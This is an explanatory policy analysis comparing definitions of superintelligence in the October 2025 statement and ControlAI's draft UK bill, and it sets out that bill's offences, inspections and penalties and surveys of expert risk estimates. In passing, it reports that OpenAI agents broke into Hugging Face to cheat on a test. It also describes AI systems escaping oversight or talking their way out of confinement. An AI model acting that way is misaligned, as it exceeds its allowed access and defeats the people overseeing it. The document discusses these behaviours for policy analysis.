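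## Do the two calls mean the same thing by superintelligence?

The two calls define superintelligence differently. The October statement covers AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The ControlAI bill covers AI that could overpower or evade the British state, regardless of its other abilities. A generally superhuman system would probably meet both definitions, but a program skilled only at hacking could meet the bill's definition without meeting the statement's.

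### "Essentially all" tasks, or "most"

The Future of Life Institute set a stricter test for superintelligence in its context paragraph than in the press release for the same launch. The context paragraph requires AI to outperform all humans "significantly" and at "essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin defined superintelligence only as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at 600 tasks on a list of 1,000 would meet the press release's definition but fall far short of the context paragraph's. Bloomberg's description, AI "vastly more capable than humans", doesn't mention tasks.

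The context paragraph is the better guide to what the signatories meant, because it appears directly above the sentence they signed. But some of them understood the term differently. Stephen Fry, for example, said in the press release that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, which makes danger part of the meaning.

Hinton's phrase in September 2026 was AI "smarter than ourselves". This also defines superintelligence by ability, but more loosely, since he did not say which tasks the AI must do better, by how much, or whether it must beat the best specialists or only ordinary people. He warned that people could lose control of such an AI, which would have been close to a tautology if he had meant "uncontrollable AI" by superintelligence. His words are therefore closer to the October definition than to the one in the bill he was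 supporting.

### Section 3 of the bill

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they do their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Section 2 defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Pinsent Masons quoted a nearly identical definition of superintelligence from the bill that Sobel introduced.

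Section 3 does not refer to intelligence, human performance or cognitive tasks. The word "can" means that a system need not have done harm or be inclined to do it. Even a system with entirely benevolent aims would count if it could defeat the police and the army. Section 3 is therefore also a test of ability in a sense, but only of one particular ability, which a system could have without being generally intelligent.

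The words "because of" narrow the definition. A faulty AI program that caused a week of power cuts might seriously damage national security, but it would fall outside section 3 if the damage did not result from the program defeating or evading the authorities.

### From ability to threat

Different organisations wrote the two definitions, so the contrast doesn't show that either changed its mind. But Sobel's wording did change. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, December 2025), he described the companies' goal as AI that can "outcompete humans at most cognitive and economically valuable tasks". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI was already defining superintelligence as a threat. Friedman quoted him that month describing it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

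Sobel used Miotti's words in 2026, when he worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Miotti's words appear only in a list of subjects that a six-monthly government report must cover, and the shutdown powers don't depend on them. The words describe AI systems with those three powers, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", so superintelligent AI is one example of a wider class. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* therefore overstates the case when it says the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. Computer Weekly reported that eleven MPs supported the amendment but the government did not endorse it. Lord Clement-Jones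 later proposed similar powers in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

Section 3 keeps the idea of a threat to the state but changes the details. It replaces "international stability", which no court could easily measure, with four named British authorities, and it leaves out "autonomously". That omission matters because Sobel's argument for treating superintelligence as a security threat depends on autonomy. In PoliticsHome he wrote that a superintelligence would not be a weapon that a country could wield, "but a threat actor in its own right". Under section 3, a powerful system that did only what its human operator told it could still be one that "can cause serious damage". A court might decide that the system must be able to use its "capabilities to neutralise" the authorities on its own. But section 5 includes "independently"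 in its definitions of dangerous skills, so section 3 could have included it too.

Other supporters of a ban combine the two ideas. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary who signed the October statement, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that superintelligent AI would be more capable than humans "across every domain" and able to evade their control. In the United States, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, use two alternative tests, and a system that meets either one counts as superintelligent:

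- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Their ability test is much easier to meet than the October one, because a system only has to match people, and only across a broad range of tasks.

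### What each test can measure

Researchers can measure ability fairly directly by giving a system and a group of people the same tasks and comparing the results. They can repeat the test with each new model, and the system doesn't have to do anything dangerous. Deciding whether the scores amount to superintelligence is harder, because someone has to choose the tasks, find the best human at each, and decide how many failures "essentially all" allows. Experts could disagree about the same scores. Companies already make such judgements about their own products. Axios reported that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with broadly human-level abilities.

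Testing how much of a threat a system poses avoids the question of what counts as intelligence. Evaluators can measure parts of that threat, for instance by letting an agent attack a copy of a government network. But they cannot test whether a system could defeat the army, so they would always have to forecast that.

Whether a system counts as a superintelligence under section 3 also depends on the country's defences. An unchanged system could stop qualifying if the police and intelligence services repaired the weaknesses it exploits, or start qualifying if they let their defences decay. This makes sense for a law about national security, but a developer couldn't tell from its own tests alone whether a system is legal. An ability score avoids this problem but doesn't measure how well protected the country is.

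### Three cases

Three imaginary systems show how far the definitions differ. The first proves major theorems but is weak at everything else. The second is a hacking agent that could disable the computer systems the state runs on, but is not superhuman in general. The third is superhuman at nearly everything, and its developers have confined it securely.

| Definition | Theorem prover | Hacking agent | Confined superhuman system |
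|---|---|---|---|
| October context paragraph | No | No | Yes |
| October press release | No | No | Yes |
| Hinton's "smarter than ourselves" | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Shutdown amendment's wording | No | Only if it can also escape oversight and upend international stability | No |
| ControlAI bill, section 3 | No, unless its mathematics helps it defeat the authorities | Yes | Probably |
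| Sanders and Casar's bill | No | Possibly, under the second test | Yes |

The theorem prover causes the least disagreement. AI has made real progress in proving theorems, and according to the blog post *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton has pointed to its recent success with conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But mathematics is only one field, so the system fails the October test however good its proofs are. It normally fails section 3 as well, because proving theorems wouldn't let it neutralise a police force. If it could use its mathematics to break the codes that protect military communications, however, it would be a superintelligence under the bill even if it were bad at everything else.

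The October definition and the bill conflict most clearly over the hacking agent. Much weaker agents of this kind already exist. As well as the attack on Hugging Face, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions reports of AI agents conducting cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. None of these attacks disabled a state. An agent that could disable one would meet section 3 because it could render the government or the armed forces ineffective. It would not be a superintelligence in the October sense, since a system that can only hack doesn't outperform people at nearly everything. Someone who supports the October prohibition could therefore consistently oppose banning such an agent, or prefer to deal with it under ordinary computer crime law.

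The two texts conflict in the opposite way over the confined system. It meets the October definition, because confinement doesn't make a system less capable. Confinement would matter only later, as evidence that scientists might consider when deciding whether development is safe. The shutdown amendment's wording does not cover it, since a securely confined system cannot "escape human oversight".

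Whether the confined system is a superintelligence under section 3 depends on the word "can". It is one if "can" refers to what the system could do once free, but not if it refers to what the system can do from inside its confinement. The first reading fits better with "because of its capabilities", and other parts of the bill support it. Under section 7, a developer accused of intentionally developing a superintelligence cannot use voluntary safety arrangements as a defence. Under section 8, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless gives no credit for extra precautions meant to manage a superintelligence's risks rather than to prevent its development. These rules apply only if the system counts as a superintelligence, so they don't settle what section 3 means, but they suggest that the drafters expected developers to cite confinement as a defence and wanted courts to reject that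 defence.

This case may have no real examples for some time. A peer who co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI told the Lords in January 2026 that "no method exists to contain or control smarter-than-human AI systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Confinement is hard partly because a useful system has to give people answers, and it could use those answers to persuade them to let it out. The drafters had good reason not to let a developer's promise of secure confinement decide whether the law applies.

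### Is a test of ability too vague?

The word "superintelligence" has no settled meaning. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence* called it "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition", and the UK government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that its definition was still under debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In September, Donald Trump announced at the United Nations that he was renaming AI "superintelligence", according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026). If the word is used that way, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI.

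Politicians can also exploit the uncertainty in the other direction. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Narayan's argument also assumes that a superintelligence must be a very large language model, which neither call's definition requires.

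The October signatories could leave such questions to whoever drafted the law, and Max Tegmark argued that they should. ControlAI was drafting a bill, so it had to address them, and it answered the objection by dropping the comparison with humans. That removed one kind of vagueness, but section 3 still doesn't specify how much damage is "serious". The shutdown amendment is clearer. It describes a catastrophic risk as one reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security, defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The bill would be easier to apply if section 3 included a similar list.

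### Does a test of threat cover too much, or detect danger too late?

Section 3 could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. The definition of an AI system is broad, and almost any successful criminal tool helps someone "circumvent" the police, so only the requirement of serious damage to national security excludes ordinary malware. The ban also binds the government, whose own weapons could qualify. For example, software that directs a swarm of military drones might be able to overwhelm British forces as well as foreign ones.

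Miotti told Friedman that a ban on superintelligence would leave benign specialised AI untouched. He is right about a system that designs medicines or reads X-rays, since it has no way of overpowering the authorities. His answer doesn't address the drones, which are specialised but not benign. The drafters could meet that objection by adding "autonomously" to section 3, but the ban would then allow a very dangerous system that still takes orders.

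The objection about timing is more serious. A system meets the definition in section 3 only once it can defeat or evade the same authorities who would have to enforce the law against it. An inspector who waited for proof that a system met the definition might be too late to switch it off.

The bill addresses this with measures that would apply before any system meets the definition. Section 13 would require developers to take precautions against improving certain dangerous skills in their systems, such as hacking and manipulating people. Under section 29, the home secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time if one of those skills was "approaching" a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. Section 34 would require the government to prepare emergency plans within six months of the bill becoming law and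 rehearse them every six months after publication.

These powers largely answer the objection, provided that somebody notices the skills improving in time. The government would have to measure what AI systems can do, so the bill still relies on tests. Section 13 lets ministers prescribe evaluation methods and thresholds, though passing a threshold would be only evidence of a material improvement, not proof. The tests would at least be narrower than a comparison with all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. For example, an evaluator can count how many protected networks an agent breaks into without deciding whether the agent is more intelligent than a person.

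## What would the bill that Hinton backed make illegal?

The ControlAI bill would make it a crime in the UK to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, or to automate AI research. Developers would have to take precautions against their systems becoming better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and creating dangerous technology. The home secretary could send inspectors into laboratories and order them to stop work, and an individual could go to prison for life. The October statement did not ask for any of these enforcement measures.

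The wording and section numbers below come from the draft on ControlAI's website in May 2026. The bill that Sobel introduced in September may differ, and it is unclear whether Parliament has printed its own text. The bill's parliamentary title, according to Stan, is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, but the draft's title also includes "Security". Pinsent Masons quoted the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", which could be a copying error or a later edit. However, the main features that Pinsent Masons listed in September all appear in the May draft, so the draft is a good guide to what the bill would do, though not necessarily to its exact wording.

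### Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence

Section 7 contains the main offence, which a person could commit intentionally or recklessly. The intentional version covers activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence, which the draft defines as a system able to overpower or evade the British state. The reckless version covers people who disregard the risk that their work will have that result.

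Prosecutors would not need a developer to admit to the intentional version of the offence, which few would do. Under section 7(2), facilitating superintelligence includes automated AI research and any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of four dangerous skills. A team that deliberately made its model better at hacking could therefore commit the main offence without having thought about superintelligence. It could not defend itself by showing that it hoped to do good or that the work was secondary to other research.

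To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that there was a substantial risk that the work could lead to a superintelligence, and that the developer ignored that risk or carried on when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped. Section 8 makes both easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in one of the four skills. If the developer also broke the official safety rules in a way connected with the risk, that is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

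Under section 8(4), developers get credit for extra precautions that help prevent a superintelligence, but not for those that only manage one. Suppose one company halts training whenever a test shows a jump in hacking ability, and another lets training run but keeps the model on a sealed computer with an off switch. The court must consider the first company's precaution but gives the second company no credit, because a sealed computer is useful only once the dangerous system exists. This is harsh on developers who believe in containment, but it follows from Sobel's view that nobody could control a superintelligence.

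Because of the sealed computer, the second company's director might still get a shorter sentence than a director who took no precautions. Under section 17(4), a judge must take account of any steps to "prevent, limit or mitigate" the risk of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence.

Section 9 makes it a crime to deploy or operate a superintelligence intentionally, but not recklessly. It leaves open whether the person must know that the system is a superintelligence. English courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, so they would probably acquit a customer who had rented the system in good faith.

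### Computing power

The rest of the draft mostly covers precursors, which are resources, skills and research goals that bring a superintelligence closer. The only resource it lists is computing power, meaning the capacity of chips and machines built mainly for AI work.

Under section 12, the home secretary could designate suppliers of computing power, such as data centre operators, giving priority to those with a significant share of national capacity. A designated supplier would have to record who its customers are, how much capacity each gets and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It would also have to send the government regular reports on its largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using its machines to commit an offence under the bill.

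ControlAI's draft would not limit how much computing power a developer may use, so a training run of any size could be legal. Officials would use the records to decide which laboratories to examine. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, would outlaw training above a fixed number of calculations.

### The four precursor skills

Section 5 lists four skills that the home secretary must treat as precursors:

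- **Cyberattack:** breaking into computer systems without permission.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. The definition excludes opinions and other expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects.
- **Acquiring money:** obtaining enough money or credit to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
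- **Dangerous technology:** designing, making or buying technology that puts the public at substantial risk, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use it independently. It still counts as independent if a person just supplies a password or carries out its instructions. In PoliticsHome, Sobel described what appears to be a real case, in which OpenAI agents looking for ways to cheat on a test broke into Hugging Face in July to steal the information they needed. If they did this without human direction, as Sobel wrote, they already had the first skill.

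The offence would be failing, without a reasonable excuse, to take precautions that the home secretary prescribes. It would not be illegal for a model to have one of the four skills or, under section 13, to improve in one by accident. Developers would have to filter out of their training data any material that teaches the skills, and avoid rewarding a model for using them. They would also have to watch for harmless abilities that tend to bring dangerous ones with them, such as programming, since a model that can repair a security flaw has usually learned enough to exploit one.

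Section 13 counts an improvement as material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the skill. But that definition applies only to section 13. Sections 7 and 8 use the same phrase for an offence that carries life imprisonment, but don't define it. Courts would probably borrow the definition from section 13, but a criminal law this severe should not rely on them to do so.

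### Automated AI research

Section 14 bans automated AI research outright instead of requiring precautions. Section 6 defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". The research can include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, running experiments, producing training data and designing chips.

Most of the ban's reach depends on what material autonomy means. An AI system has it if two things are true:

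- The system decides or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research.
- No person specified or approved those goals, designs or methods before each material stage.

An AI system may therefore propose an experiment, and even carry it out, as long as a person approves the plan first. Reading the results afterwards is not enough. The draft doesn't specify how carefully the person must read the plan. Its definition of the four skills doesn't count human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 has no such rule. A researcher who quickly approved 200 plans might keep a laboratory within the law without supervising its work. Adding those words to section 6 would close this loophole.

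### Inspections, orders and penalties

The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis, as Des Browne pointed out in RUSI. Section 25 of the draft bill would make access compulsory. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and test any AI system they found. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the tests, presumably so that the company could not train the model to pass them. The home secretary could authorise an inspection without a warrant, either of anyone with monitoring duties or of anyone reasonably suspected of illegal development.

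Three kinds of order would support the inspections. A suspension notice would stop an activity when the home secretary reasonably believes that someone has broken the law, or is likely to, and that continuing the activity could contribute to a superintelligence. A preservation notice would forbid a company to delete or alter evidence. An emergency direction could halt even lawful work, and the home secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for each renewal.

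| Section | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing a superintelligence, or facilitating it, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| 9 | Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligence | As for section 7 |
| 13 | Failing to take the prescribed precautions | A fine that the home secretary sets by regulation |
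| 14 | Intentionally automating AI research | As for section 7 |
| 19 | Concealing information | Two years' imprisonment, a fine, or both |
| 30 | Obstructing inspectors or disobeying an order | Two years' imprisonment, a fine, or both |

The £18 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below £180 million, because 10% of any larger turnover exceeds £18 million. A company with worldwide turnover of £50 billion could face a fine of £5 billion. If it continued the offence, the court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about £6.8 million, for each day.

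On conviction, the court must also seize the models, data, code and hardware involved and have them destroyed, unless investigators need them. The American bill is harsher on companies in one respect. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, offending companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced closure.

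Employees could be guilty as well as their employer. Under section 22, anyone partly responsible for another person's offence is treated as having committed it. To have a defence, an accused individual must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected what a project was for and stayed on it would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known.

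The May draft also contains mistakes. Section 20 sets the fine for breaking "section 13(7)", but that subsection places a duty on the home secretary. The developers' offence is in section 13(9). Section 18 refers to a section 14(1) that does not exist. A court might correct these mistakes, but defence lawyers would use them, and Parliament would need to fix them before passing the bill.

### A worked example

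A hypothetical UK laboratory trains an AI agent to write software. Before training, the agent can break into 5 of 50 practice networks without help. Afterwards it can break into 30, although nobody tried to teach it hacking. The agent also proposes new training experiments and runs them overnight, and the researchers read the results in the morning.

The agent is probably not a superintelligence, since breaking into practice networks is far easier than disabling a state. Using it would therefore not be an offence under section 9. The laboratory's cloud supplier might have to record the laboratory as a customer, but renting the machines would be legal.

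The rise from 5 networks to 30 is almost certainly a material improvement in cyberattack skill. The laboratory has committed no offence under section 13 if it filtered its data, avoided rewarding break-ins and checked whether programming practice was making the agent a better hacker, as the regulations required. If it skipped those steps without a reasonable excuse, it faces a fine.

The same improvement could also lead to a charge under section 7. The laboratory did not design the training to improve hacking, so its programming work does not count as intentional, but a court could more easily find it reckless. The court would presume a substantial risk because the agent's hacking improved, and a breach of the section 13 rules would normally prove the other elements of recklessness. A laboratory that followed the rules would be in a stronger position but could still be found reckless. If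 a test halfway through training had shown the agent breaking into 20 networks and the researchers had carried on, prosecutors could argue that a reasonable laboratory would have stopped.

The overnight experiments would cause the laboratory the most trouble. The agent acts with material autonomy because it chooses the methods and nobody approves them before the experiments start. The laboratory has committed the section 14 offence if it set the agent up to run these experiments and they make up a substantial part of the research. It has probably also committed the intentional offence in section 7, since automated research counts as facilitating superintelligence. Its directors could face life imprisonment, even though they may regard the practice as ordinary engineering.

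The laboratory could stay outside section 14 by having a researcher read and approve each plan in the evening before the agent runs the same experiments overnight. The hacking problem would remain. Even if the laboratory obeyed every rule, the home secretary could issue an emergency direction if the agent's skill was approaching a level that threatened national security.

### How much of today's research would be illegal?

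London-based Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't measure what section 14 would prohibit, so it doesn't show that the other 12% would be illegal.

Some of the 12% would be legal. An agent that tidies a file or fixes a small bug does not decide how the research proceeds, and a person may already have approved the project. Much of a large company's code also has nothing to do with AI research. But some of the 88% could be illegal, because a human can contribute to a code change without approving the plan in advance. An engineer who corrects an agent's experiment after it has run has contributed, but too late to satisfy section 6.

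The percentage also measures only how far automation has gone, while section 6 defines the banned activity by its objective. A team building an automated researcher could break the law while people still steered nearly all its work. Leading developers are trying to build one, and their employees said in July that the companies believed they could be close. The bill would probably allow most AI-assisted programming, provided that people approved the research plans, but it would outlaw building an automated researcher, which is a central ambition of these companies.

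### Is the bill too broad?

Lawyers quoted in the press have said more about existing law than about the bill's clauses. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that some industry-specific rules and general emergency laws could apply to AI, but that there was "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Copyright restricts training data, but he said that a developer who infringes it usually risks a lawsuit from the owners rather than prosecution. Pinsent Masons noted that businesses can already be liable under private law for harm their AI causes, even unintentionally. The bill would make a large change by adding criminal punishment before any harm occurs, though compensation afterwards is little use against a risk of extinction.

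Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the sharpest public criticism of breadth, arguing that, by the American sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. Only part of this applies to the British draft. Sobel's example of the Hugging Face attack suggests that current agents have at least one precursor skill, but his bill would let a company keep a model that has one. The company could not deliberately make the model materially better at that skill, or neglect the precautions against an accidental improvement. For the four skills, the draft is closer to a freeze at today's level than to a ban on today's AI.

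Even a freeze could affect much ordinary work. General improvements in reasoning and programming tend to make a model better at hacking too, so a developer might be unable to improve its main product without improving a precursor skill. The other definitions are also broader than their names suggest. An agent that ran a profitable online shop and could afford to hire a contractor might count as able to acquire financial resources. The definition of dangerous technology mentions vehicles "capable of causing physical harm". Every car fits that description, but the technology must also present a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

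The difficult cases are general-purpose systems, so Miotti's assurance to Friedman about benign specialised AI doesn't settle this. Sobel argued in LabourList that an international prohibition would redirect the industry's energy towards "genuinely valuable" AI. But a coding agent can be valuable and also better at hacking than its predecessor, so valuable AI is harder to separate from dangerous AI than he suggested.

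Section 13 of the draft provides a better reply than either of them. It requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, and before making the rules the home secretary must give Parliament evidence that they restrict no more than the threats require. Sensible rules could therefore place a light burden on an online shop and a heavy one on a company training the most powerful models. But this protection covers only the precautions, not the intentional offence in section 7. A company that trained an agent to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, with their permission, could still be prosecuted under that section for improving the agent's hacking skill.

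According to Figueiredo, the government said that a ban was not the "right approach" but left open narrower measures against national security risks. One such measure would keep the bill's inspections and emergency directions and reserve the heaviest penalties for developers who ignore them. This would avoid many of the problems caused by the bill's breadth, but companies could work towards superintelligence until an official stepped in.

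### How much power would ministers have?

The home secretary, rather than Parliament, would write many of the bill's most important rules, including the precautions, the test thresholds, the fines for ignoring the precautions, and any additions to the lists of precursors. This makes sense because AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate, and a threshold fixed in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

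Parliament would have more control over some of these rules than others. Both Houses would have to vote to approve new precursor skills. The precautions would become law unless one House voted to reject them, which rarely happens. The stronger procedure seems to be intended for new kinds of banned research too, but because of another wrong cross-reference, a home secretary could argue that the weaker one applies. Adding a computing supplier to the official register would take only a notice, while removing one would require Parliament's approval.

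Emergency directions are also more tightly limited than suspension notices. An emergency direction lasts at most six months unless renewed, and the home secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would work. A suspension notice has no maximum length and no such test, so a minister who wanted to close a project for two years might prefer one. The draft creates no right of appeal to a tribunal. A company could ask a court for judicial review, but the court would mainly examine whether the decision was lawful and rational, and would be reluctant to second-guess a minister on national security.

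Expert advice could make these powers safer. The American bill would create an agency with an advisory board of independent experts, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary would have to consider the best available scientific evidence when setting the precautions, but the draft doesn't create a board to provide it. The home secretary could delegate enforcement to another public body. The AI Security Institute would be a natural choice, though the draft doesn't name it.

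A reluctant minister could also delay parts of the ban. The four skills and automated AI research count as precursors only once the home secretary has listed them in regulations. Under the draft, the home secretary "must" do this, but there is no deadline, so the ban on automated research could have no effect for months after the rest of the law came into force, unless a court ordered the minister to act.

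### What would happen to safety research?

Safety researchers sometimes have to make a system more dangerous to study it. For example, an evaluator may give a copy of a model extra training in hacking to find out how well the model could hack if someone misused it. This training is designed to improve a precursor skill, so it appears to fall within the intentional offence in section 7. The bill has no defence for good purposes and no exemption for government researchers, because its prohibitions bind the Crown.

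Section 14 creates a different problem because it would also restrict AI systems that do safety research. The draft's definition of AI research includes designing "evaluation methods" and testing AI systems. Unless a person approved each stage, an agent that invented and ran its own safety tests would be as illegal as one that invented ways to make models more powerful. Some researchers hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the work of making AI safe, since the problem is hard and there are few human experts.

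The drafters could reply that an exemption would defeat the rule, because almost every leading company describes its work as a contribution to safety. That is a fair point, since the techniques overlap heavily and an automated safety researcher could easily be used to build stronger models. The bill also still allows supervised safety work if a human approves it. The approval requirement would slow researchers down without stopping them, which is arguably what a safety law should do to automated research.

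The same reply doesn't work for the evaluator who trains a copy to hack, because human approval is irrelevant to that part of section 7. The draft requires a scheme to encourage people to report accidents without fear of prosecution, but the evaluator's training is deliberate. The scheme also might not be in place when the offences take effect, three months after the bill becomes law, because the home secretary would have six months to set it up.

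A licence would solve most of this. The Home Office already licenses laboratories to hold illegal drugs for research, and it could license named evaluators to train dangerous skills into a model under secure conditions and then destroy it. The May draft doesn't provide for such licences, so the evaluators best placed to warn the government about a dangerous model could be committing a crime by testing it thoroughly.

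## When would the ban end?

The prohibition in the October 2025 statement would end only after scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence will be developed safely and the public strongly supported building it. In September 2026, Hinton mentioned only the first condition, as a reason not to build superintelligence now. ControlAI's draft includes neither condition and sets no end date, so its prohibition would last until Parliament repealed or amended it.

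### What proof of safety would change

If nearly all AI scientists agreed by 2035 that a new method made superintelligence safe, and a large majority of the public wanted it built, both of the October statement's conditions for ending the ban would be met. A government might keep the ban for other reasons, but the statement would no longer call for it. Hinton's reason for calling development foolish would also be gone.

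Under the ControlAI draft, the directors of a British company that used the method could still go to prison for life. The project's benefits would be no defence, and no section lets the home secretary suspend the offence if scientists change their minds. The company would have to persuade Parliament to change the law.

Under the draft, emergency directions expire unless the home secretary renews them, and the home secretary must reassess the case for the prescribed precautions at least every six months. The prohibition itself has no review. Its purpose, under section 1, is to "achieve and maintain" the effective prevention of superintelligence in the UK. In effect the ban is permanent, like the one Bernie Sanders has proposed in the United States, though the draft doesn't use the word "permanent".

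Evidence of safety could still help a developer show that the ban doesn't cover its system. Section 3 covers only systems that can overpower or evade the authorities, so a brilliant system that could do neither would not count as a superintelligence. But the developer would have to show that the system is unable to do these things, not just that it behaves well. The draft still bans a system that could defeat the army but would never try to, and a great deal of safety research aims to produce systems of that kind.

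British criminal laws rarely expire, so it is not unusual that the bill has no end date. A condition for lifting the ban would also invite lawsuits, because a company could ask a judge to rule that scientists had reached a consensus, and judges are badly placed to decide that. Leaving the decision to Parliament avoids this problem, but it would let a government with a secure majority repeal the ban while scientists still disagreed and most voters opposed repeal. The October conditions rule that out. The bill's ban would also be harder to end with evidence than the October one, because no scientific finding would trigger a decision to lift it.

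Hinton could support the bill now and its repeal later without contradicting himself. But a bill that included a way to lift the ban would fit his September words better. For example, Parliament could ask an independent scientific panel to report every two years, and allow a vote to suspend section 7 only after a favourable report.

### Who counts as a scientist?

The October sentence doesn't specify which scientists must agree, how many of them, or who would announce their agreement. The choice of scientists could decide the result, because different groups give very different estimates of the danger.

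A 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The organisers of a Harvard event later asked their audience nearly the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates collected from a standing panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026.

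| Who answered | Outcome they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
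| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable because their outcomes and dates differ. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on the subject, and most people at the summit had long ago chosen to make the risk their life's work. One commenter on the summit survey thought the organisers had invited a cluster that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Even within this like-minded group, individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

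O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that questions about the probability of catastrophe hide the diversity of scientific opinion. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk and 4.0% concerned alignment and control (whether AI does what people intend). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

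The 3.4% figure reflects researchers' priorities, so it would be weak evidence if a company cited it to show that scientists think superintelligence is safe. A researcher who worries most about misinformation this year may also believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, and one who expects superintelligence in 2080 has little reason to name it as today's main worry. The result does show that most people in Hinton's field do not rank his chief concern first.

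Some researchers at the leading companies are far more alarmed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These researchers chose to speak out, so their estimates don't show what their colleagues think. But a "consensus" that excluded the people responsible for making these systems safe would persuade few others.

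### How much agreement, and about what?

None of these surveys asked whether superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Answering that from their probabilities requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Max Tegmark has cited the rule that a nuclear reactor's meltdown risk must be below one in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the expert panel's 10% is about one in 700 a year, and its 2% is about one in 3,700. Both exceed the reactor limit, and the accident would be far worse than a meltdown.

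A 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers measured acceptable risk more directly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Few of them would count as scientists under the October statement's condition, but asking AI researchers a similar question would test consensus better than another average probability would.

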